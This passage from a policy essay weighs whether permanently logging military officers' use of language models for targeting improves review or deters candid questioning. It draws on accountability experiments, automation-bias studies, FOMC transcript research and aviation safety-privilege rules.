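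The effect of accountability also depends on whether people must answer for how they made a decision (process accountability) or for whether they were right (outcome accountability). In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to one of these, both or neither. Over ten months, the forecasters answered up to 137 questions about the chances of events such as a North Korean missile test. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the others. Outcome accountability improved accuracy more than process accountability did, and the gap grew over time. But forecasters under process accountability shared their knowledge in a way that made other people more accurate.

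Most logs lend themselves to process accountability, because an inspector can easily check that an officer opened the estimate, ticked the boxes and gave a reason. Chang and colleagues point out that following standard practice is politically prudent, since people can say they did all they could even if the result is bad. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, apply the same point to intelligence agencies and warn that process accountability can become a bureaucratic ritual.

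Judging officers by outcomes instead of process would be difficult in targeting, because after an officer rejects a target, often nobody learns what was in the building. A forecast about a missile test, by contrast, can be checked by a fixed date. People can also manipulate outcome measures. Tetlock and Mellers mention managers at the food company Heinz who timed shipments so that their earnings rose every year, because their bonuses depended on it. Officers could improve their records by taking on the easy targets. It makes sense to hold officers accountable for both process and outcomes, and to have a different command check the outcomes.

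### How far students and doctors stand in for officers

Students have no career at stake and little training, so they may check less than officers would. But trained people can also rely too much on automation. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that the interface contributes to automation bias even among pilots. Michael Bernstein, who led the juror studies, told AJMC (2026) that incorrect AI output can lead radiologists to make errors they didn't make without the AI.

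Doctors are a better match because they make life-and-death decisions under professional rules. But a radiologist mostly fears a civil suit that lay jurors would decide, while an officer is more likely to fear a bad evaluation, a command investigation or a court-martial, where other service members would judge. A radiologist can also usually order another scan, but an officer planning a strike may have no safe way to get a closer look while the enemy is moving and a superior wants an answer.

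Even research on combat tasks often uses students. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 undergraduates performed a simulated combat task. The experiment varied accountability and whether the aid was 60% or 80% reliable. The older aids in these experiments also gave short prompts, while a language model can produce three paragraphs of confident argument, which people may find harder to resist.

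None of these experiments compares officers whose reviews go into a permanent log with officers whose reviews don't, which is the comparison needed to test the objection. A staff exercise could make it by giving every team the same model advice, some of it wrong, and telling a random half that inspectors would read a full log. If the objection is right, the logged teams would accept more of the wrong advice. The organisers should also count how often each team rejects good advice, since logging might make officers more suspicious of all advice.

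### The case that logging improves review

The same psychology also supports the counter-argument that logging could make officers more careful. Officers who expect to explain their reasoning to someone whose views they don't know have a reason to look for weak points in it before they sign. A log comes closer to creating that expectation than the usual arrangement, in which an officer knows the commander's opinion and may never be questioned by anyone else.

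Officers would fear blame even without a log, because they know investigators will question everyone who worked on the target after a disastrous strike. Without a log, an officer who objected can't prove it, and one who approved the target with little review can claim to have spent an hour on it. Removing the log would therefore take away careful officers' protection without removing most of the fear.

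Rubber-stamping is very hard to detect without a log, because a signed estimate looks the same whether the commander checked every source or none. Nobody could calculate how often officers overrule the model or find the approvals that took ten seconds. A headquarters that stopped logging to prevent rubber-stamping would therefore have no way of knowing whether that had worked.

I think this is stronger than the objection if the log records how people reviewed the advice.

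 If the log records only whether they agreed, the objection has more force, since officers can then satisfy an inspector just by agreeing.

### Recording a judgement before seeing the model's

One way to encourage genuine review is to make officers commit to a view before they see the model's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance on AI. It may also reduce the blame officers face for disagreeing with the model. In the study that Penn State describes, 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after.

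The method takes time, as AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* acknowledges. It also works better for images than for summaries. An officer can decide whether an image shows a depot by looking at it, but can't judge a summary of 40 reports in advance without reading the reports, which would defeat the purpose of the tool. A headquarters could require the method for every strike recommendation and for a small random sample of summaries.

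Officers can get around a requirement to record their own judgement before seeing the model's output by entering something vague, such as "probably valid", or by getting the model's answer from a colleague first. Asking for a definite answer and a percentage makes vague entries harder. The log can show that an officer recorded a judgement before the output appeared on their own screen, but not whether they had already seen it on someone else's.

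### Written justifications

Solomon's proposal would require a brief justification with each approval. Asking for the reason after the officer has clicked "approve" encourages bolstering. It would be better to ask beforehand what would make the target invalid and whether the officer has checked for it.

Approving and rejecting should also take equal effort. *Bias in the Loop* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. Those who had to type the right value whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment as an example of how a preference for mental shortcuts contributes to automation bias. A form that lets officers approve with one click but makes them write a paragraph to reject encourages approval, even among officers who don't fear blame.

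The easiest way to game a written justification is to have a model write it. An officer can paste in the estimate and ask for two sentences supporting approval. The result will probably be more specific than what a tired commander would write, so an inspector can't treat a well-written justification as evidence that the officer thought about the decision. It may even give the officer a false sense of understanding. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people who had fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal but learned the least.

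The request will be in the log if the officer uses the headquarters' own chat tool, but not if the officer uses a personal phone. A short conversation is harder to fake, so an inspector could pick a few approvals each day and ask the officers, within an hour of the approval and without a screen, what the sources were and which one they trusted least. This would take about five minutes per officer, though officers could still prepare if they knew their turn was coming.

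### Reading times and override rates

Reading times and override rates (the share of advice that officers reject) are easy to measure with software but also easy to manipulate. An officer can leave an estimate open without reading it. If commanders set a minimum reading time, many approvals will come just after it has passed.

Override rates have a worse problem, because they don't depend on which recommendations an officer rejects. Suppose a model gives 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects those 50, for an override rate of 5%. An officer who rejects 50 at random has the same rate, but on average catches only two or three of the wrong ones and approves the rest. A target for overrides would therefore reward arbitrary rejection. These measures can't show whether the approvals were right, but they are useful for deciding where to look, for example at an officer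 who approved 300 targets in a row in under 20 seconds each.

### Sampling approvals

A second officer can repeat a random sample of reviews without knowing the original decision or what happened afterwards. At the Iran campaign's average of 340 targets a day, a 5% sample would be 17 targets. At half an hour each, they would take eight and a half hours, or about one officer's working day.

The sample would catch persistent carelessness but not every mistake. If an officer approves 20 flawed targets in a month, there is a 64% chance that the sample includes at least one. After three months at that rate, the chance rises to 95%. The sample should also include rejections, so that inspectors find officers who reject sound advice as well as those who accept bad advice.

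A unit can defeat sampling by choosing which cases are reviewed or by having friends review each other's work. Software should therefore select the cases at random after the decision, and the second reviewer should come from another command. Choosing reviewers who are sceptical of AI may also help, since sceptical participants in *Bias in the Loop* detected errors more reliably.

Adding another signature to every approval is less promising. Cummings cites research on "social loafing", in which people take less responsibility for a task when they share it with a group, and suggests that the computer may become another member of the group. Three officers might each assume that another has checked the sources. A second reviewer who doesn't know what the first decided can't rely on them in this way.

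### Planted errors

The most direct test is to give officers some advice that the testers know is wrong, such as a summary that counts one report as two sources. If a careful reviewer catches 80% of such errors, the chance of that reviewer catching two or fewer out of ten is about one in 13,000, so such a low score would be strong evidence of a problem. It wouldn't show whether the cause was fear of blame, automation bias or haste. To distinguish these, the testers could vary the conditions, for instance by giving some officers more time.

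Planted errors are dangerous in live targeting because an undetected one could lead to a strike. They belong mainly in exercises, or in a separate queue not connected to any weapon. Officers may behave better in an exercise than on an ordinary night shift, so the results will probably look better than normal performance. Officers can also warn each other about the planted errors, learn to recognise their style, or reject anything unusual during a test week. Testers should keep changing the errors and mix in advice that is unusual but correct. Every planted error must be labelled in the log for later investigators, but the officers under test must not be able to see the label.

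### Making disagreement less costly

All of these designs work better if an honest disagreement doesn't ruin a career. The juror studies suggest that telling reviewers how often the AI is wrong could help, and this is easy to do. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, half the participants sided with the patient, but only a third did when they knew how often the AI's all-clear was wrong. Brown University quotes Bernstein as saying that people have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict AI when they know the AI isn't perfect.

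A military log could store the model's measured error rate for the task at the time of the decision, and rules could require investigators to consider it before they judge an officer who overruled the model. An officer who rejected a correct recommendation would look much more reasonable if the system was known to be wrong one time in five. The rate has to come from tests on similar material, because a supplier's error rate for summarising news articles does little to predict the rate for intelligence reports. For many military uses, nobody may have measured it yet.

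## Whether logging deters candid use

Candid use means asking a tool half-formed, doubtful or embarrassing questions without fear of how they will look later. A captain may ask a language model what a term in a target file means because asking the major would be humiliating. A planner uneasy about an estimate can ask "what am I missing?" and perhaps learn that two of its four sources are the same. Planners also examine bad options on purpose. Armies use red teams to attack their own plans, and a staff that has worked through an unlawful option can explain to an impatient commander why it is unlawful.

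The objection is that officers will stop asking such questions if each one goes into a permanent log under their name.

### One entry, two readers

Suppose a military planner had typed, "Write a plan to hit the depot tonight without checking it again. Then tell me what's wrong with it." Verifying a target is a legal duty, so in the first sentence the planner is asking for a plan that breaks the law.

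A hostile reader, such as a journalist with one leaked page, would quote only that sentence. Less than five minutes after that entry, the planner deleted the warning about the sources. Together, the two entries suggest that the planner knew the intelligence was weak, wanted a strike anyway and removed the evidence.

A fair reader would notice that the planner asks for the plan's faults in the second sentence, and would then check what the planner did with the answer. If the planner requested a new drone flight over the depot at 09:30, the question was probably a test. If the planner sent the plan to the strike cell without its list of faults, the hostile reading is much more plausible. The entry alone is consistent with both readings. Adding "for red-team purposes" wouldn't help for long, because an officer with bad intentions can type that too.

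If the prosecution at a court-martial quotes a log selectively, the defence can use Military Rule of Evidence 106 to require it to introduce any other part that in fairness belongs with the quotation. Newspapers and superiors writing evaluations have no such rule. A complete log therefore protects the planner better than a partial one, but a planner who thinks only of self-protection would not have asked the model the question at all.

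### The argument

The objection runs as follows:

1. Good use of a language model includes questions that look bad out of context.
2. Users expect superiors or investigators to read the log.
3. They therefore ask less, ask blandly, or move to tools that nobody logs.
4. The headquarters loses more this way than it gains in accountability.

The first premise is the most secure. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, made a similar point about his own committee in 1993. He told Congress that debate would suffer if members feared publication of their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions". *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) reproduces the testimony. But not every embarrassing prompt is valuable. If logging discourages an officer from asking the model to pick a target just to finish work sooner, that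 is a benefit.

The second premise has some support. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) reports interviews with current and former defence personnel shortly after the portal opened. Several wanted to know where their queries went and who could see them, and some worried about the lack of clear guidance on retention and logging. A reservist warned that the chatbot "feels like a friend" but what users type may not be private. These were mostly anonymous press interviews, so they can't show how common the worry is.

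But the same article also contains evidence that users do not behave as if an inspector were reading. Tyler Saltsman, whose company builds AI systems for the military, said that people naturally paste in too much context, including planning details and internal emails.

### What central bankers did when their debates became public

Nobody appears to have published a study of how logging changes the way military staff use language models. The closest evidence on the third premise comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, most members learned that an archive held typed transcripts of nearly everything they had said. Under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later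 all future ones, each after a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said before and after they knew the public would read it.

Hansen and colleagues compared how the 19 members serving at the time of the change spoke in the four years before it and the four years after. In the part of the meeting where members debate policy, the average member asked 29% fewer questions, down from about 1.4 per meeting to 1.0. Members also made 16% fewer separate statements but used 30% more words and 45% more numbers, so the debate became more like a series of prepared speeches. Some of the drop may be an artefact, because the Federal Reserve began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993 and may have removed short interjections.

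Because the economy was also changing, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members, who still had reputations to make, with members who had worked at the Federal Reserve longer. In the policy debate, the newer members reduced their questions more, kept to fewer topics and became less likely to voice dissent. Earlier in the meeting, when members give reports on the economy that they can prepare in advance, the newer members used more figures and raised a wider range of topics. Other members, including Greenspan, then took up those topics more often. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity.

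Other work on the same change focuses on dissent. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found evidence that publication made members more reluctant to disagree. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, compared 32 meetings from 1989 to 1992 with 32 from 1994 to 1997. Voting members voiced disagreement with the chairman's proposal 48 times in the first period and 27 times in the second, and their dissenting votes fell from 35 to 13. The committee changed interest rates twice as often in the second period, so a quieter economy doesn't seem to explain the decline.

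Swank and colleagues think some of the debate moved to informal meetings that nobody transcribed, as Greenspan had predicted. Laurence Meyer, a governor of the Federal Reserve from 1996, later described a board meeting held the day before the official one as "a much truer give-and-take". The heads of the regional reserve banks didn't attend it, so they missed the frank discussion. But Meyer arrived after the change, so his account can't show that such conversations were new. Members may instead have kept more of their doubts to themselves.

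Less dissent doesn't necessarily mean worse decisions. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) studied 5,570 policy recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008 in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*. After publication began, the Washington-based governors' rate of disagreement with the chairman fell from 29% to about 19%. They estimated with a model that publicity made members less likely to recommend the right policy in booms and more likely to do so in recessions. The net effect was an improvement, mainly because members who wanted to look competent and unbiased held back their own leanings. This result depends on the model's assumptions about members' motives and about which policy was right.

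These studies all examine the same change at the same committee, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Conditions at a military headquarters could make people either more or less guarded. The central bankers knew that nobody outside would read their words for five years, while an investigator might read a planner's logs within a week. But most targeting logs will stay secret, and the bankers' words would eventually be public. A planner can also often avoid using the chat tool, whereas a central banker has to attend the meeting.

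If candid questions do disappear from the log, the approvals that remain will understate how much doubt there was. The Federal Open Market Committee's votes understated doubt even though its members spoke fairly freely. *The FOMC* (Meade 2005), as later corrected, found that voting members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's interest-rate proposals 11.8% of the time but dissented in only 7.5% of official votes. Members without a vote voiced disagreement 19.3% of the time, so people may speak more freely when they don't have to put their name to the decision.

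### Reading and searching under surveillance

In June 2013, newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting data from internet companies under a programme called PRISM. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tested whether people then avoided sensitive subjects on Wikipedia. Over 32 months, he counted views of 48 articles on topics that the Department of Homeland Security associated with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb". After the revelations, average monthly views fell 19%, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

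That comparison doesn't account for trends, so Penney also estimated the immediate drop. He excluded the article on Hamas because wars in Gaza had sharply increased its traffic. Views of the other articles immediately fell by about 24%, compared with about 15% for English Wikipedia as a whole, so the general decline doesn't explain roughly nine percentage points of the drop. Views of the sensitive articles then kept falling each month, while views of Wikipedia as a whole rose.

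In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker reports a smaller drop, of about 5%, in American searches for terms likely to get someone into trouble with the government. If military users reacted similarly, they would still ask most of their sensitive questions. But a planner's job is more obviously at stake than an anonymous reader's, and the average could hide a much larger fall in the few questions that matter most.

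*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment under conditions closer to those in a headquarters. Workers relied less on AI recommendations when evaluators could see how often each worker accepted them, and their performance suffered, even though they knew the evaluators had been told to consider only expected accuracy. Their fear of being judged for using AI had some basis, because when rehired workers later rated others, they penalised three extra accepted recommendations slightly more than one wrong answer.

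These workers feared looking dependent on AI. At the Pentagon, the pressure may be the opposite, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told personnel that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day". An officer there might worry more about logs showing too little use, and fill them with safe questions. Usage figures would then be high even if nobody asked anything difficult.

### Tools that nobody logs

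For an investigator, the worst response to logging would be for users to switch to unlogged tools, because the official log could look complete while the important questions were on a personal phone. Switching could also put secrets on a company's servers.

Some personnel told DefenseScoop that they or their colleagues had used commercial models for emails, award packages and performance reviews before GenAI.mil existed. They couldn't have been avoiding its log, and convenience seems a likelier reason. A good official tool could bring such users into the log, but they might avoid a poor one whatever its logging policy. One defence official said people were "furious" that GenAI.mil offered less than NIPRGPT, an older military chatbot that the department was shutting down.

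No published survey seems to show how many service members use unapproved models for work, or how many do so to avoid a record. The Defense Department could find out with an anonymous survey. It could also compare visits to commercial chatbots from its own networks before and after it announced a new logging rule, but this would miss visits from personal phones, which a cautious officer would use to avoid a record.

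### Whether the loss outweighs the gain

Suppose a headquarters' planners ask 100 probing questions a week, and five of those questions each expose a flaw in a plan. If the number of questions fell by 29%, as it did in the Federal Reserve's policy debate, and planners dropped questions at random, the headquarters would miss one or two of those five flaws. It would miss more if planners dropped the most embarrassing questions first and those were also the most useful.

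If officers respond as newer central bankers did, logging would give the headquarters better-prepared work. It would also let an investigator find out what happened to a deleted warning. Nobody has measured these gains or the loss in a real headquarters, so the fourth premise remains unproven. A headquarters could probably also reduce the loss, which the premise treats as fixed, by limiting who can read the log and what those readers can do to officers. Officers probably care more about those limits than about whether a log exists. Aviation has used rules of this kind for decades.

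### Cockpit recordings and the safety privilege

Airliners carry a cockpit voice recorder, which stores the pilots' conversation, radio calls and background sounds. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates civil accidents, may not release the recording but publishes a transcript of the relevant parts. The Federal Aviation Administration may not use the recording to fine pilots or take away their licences, and parties to a civil lawsuit need a judge's permission to obtain anything the board has not published.

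Pilots speak candidly enough to fly the aircraft even though a cockpit voice recorder captures every word. They have little choice, since two people can't run a checklist in silence, but a military planner can work without asking the model anything awkward. The recorder also overwrites old conversations, usually before anyone has heard them, while a superior could search a chat log by name. Pilots' unions have still objected to longer recordings on privacy grounds.

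The US military runs two investigations after a serious crash, one by a safety board and a separate legal one that gathers evidence for discipline, lawsuits and the public. The board promises witnesses confidentiality, including that the service won't use their statements to punish them, evaluate them or make them pay for damage. The board's analysis and recommendations are also privileged. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Freedom of Information Act didn't require the Air Force to release such confidential statements.

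The privilege doesn't cover plain facts. Wreckage, maintenance records and flight data go to both investigations, and cockpit recordings usually do too. The second investigation has to interview the witnesses again, and they can then refuse to incriminate themselves.

In the depot case, this division would protect much less than supporters of candid use might hope. If the planner told a safety board, "I cut the warning to fit the page", that statement would be privileged, but the 09:17 prompt would not be. Like a remark on a cockpit recording, the prompt was made in the ordinary course of work, before anything had gone wrong, and no one had promised the planner confidentiality. To make officers feel freer to type, the department would need a new protection for the log itself, probably with help from Congress, since a regulation alone might not bind a court.

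### When the same log may show a crime

Aviation's protections generally don't cover crimes. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator won't use the reports to punish them, but this protection excludes accidents and criminal offences. A similar rule for flight data that airlines collect voluntarily excludes criminal and deliberate acts. If a military safety board finds signs of a crime, it is supposed to stop and alert the authority that appointed it, so that criminal investigators can take over.

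This line is harder to draw in targeting. A pilot's misjudged landing is rarely a crime, but a planner who misjudges a target may have helped to kill civilians, and whether that is criminal can depend on what the planner knew. The candid prompts are some of the best evidence of that knowledge. A privilege that covered them completely would hide this evidence from investigators and might put the United States in violation of the Geneva Conventions, which oblige states to search for and prosecute people who commit grave breaches. It could also hurt an innocent planner, who may need the 09:17 entry to prove that somebody tested the bad plan and rejected it.

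The safety privilege can therefore carry over only in part, as limits on how people use the log. A rule could forbid discipline based on a question alone, since exploring an unlawful option is not the same as carrying it out. Prosecutors could still use the question together with later acts, such as sending the plan to the strike cell. To decide what to release, the department could use a filter team, like the lawyers outside a prosecution who check seized files for privileged material. For the depot, the team would release the prompt together with the model's answer and the planner's next steps, so that the hostile reader never saw a single sentence without its context.

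### Remedies and their cost to an investigator

An unlogged space for exploratory questions would do the most to encourage candour. Some AI products already let users switch off their saved history, and the National Archives would probably treat such uncirculated notes as non-records. But an unlogged space could leave an investigator with no case. If the depot's planner had asked for the summary there, cut the warning and pasted the rest into the estimate, the official log would begin with a confident text and no sign of the warning. The software could save the full conversation whenever someone copies text out of it, but the planner could retype the text. Blocking the space from opening intelligence reports would make it much safer, but asking the model "what am I missing?" would be of little use to a planner if the model couldn't read the reports.

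Short retention keeps everything for a fixed time, such as 30 days, and then deletes it, so an investigator who arrives later has no logs to examine. Most American airliners have carried recorders that keep only the last two hours. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the recorder erased the event because nobody stopped it in time. Congress ordered a move to 25-hour recorders that year. Reports of civilian harm often take months to surface, so 30 days would be far too short for logs of targeting decisions. Deletion after a month also does little to reassure an officer who fears that a superior might read the log the next day.

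Users shouldn't decide when to delete logs. In 1998, a US Marine Corps jet cut the cable of a ski lift near Cavalese, Italy, killing 20 people. The crew had filmed part of the flight, and the navigator later burned the tape.

The military could keep the full text of logs for years but seal it until a defined trigger occurs. Triggers could include a death among friendly forces, a criminal complaint, or the same reports of civilian harm that should freeze deletion. Someone other than the commander should decide whether a trigger applies. Sealing would delay the investigation of a known disaster only by the time needed to open the log. It would hinder inspectors looking for problems before a disaster much more, because nobody could search the prompts for bad habits. Leaving approvals and edits open to random checks would still let inspectors catch careless approvals, while the prompts, which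 contain most of the half-formed thoughts, stayed sealed.

A ban on using prompts in performance reviews would barely hinder investigators, because the log would remain available for inquiries and prosecutions. The ban would make it harder to remove an officer whose questions reveal poor judgement but who has not yet caused harm. The larger problem is that a superior who has read an embarrassing question can't forget it while writing an evaluation. Workers in *Barriers to AI Adoption* held back even though their evaluators were told to judge only accuracy. Stopping superiors from reading the prompts is therefore safer than telling them to ignore what they read, and the ban should also cover counts of how often each officer uses the tool.

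For work that feeds into targeting, a sealed log combined with this ban is the best compromise. An unlogged space makes more sense for general questions that involve no operational data, such as what a doctrinal term means. Under those rules, the captain could look up the term without being logged, and the depot planner's superior would never see the 09:17 question. If a relief organisation reported eight months later that the depot had been a grain store, an investigator would see the question, the model's answer and what the planner did next.
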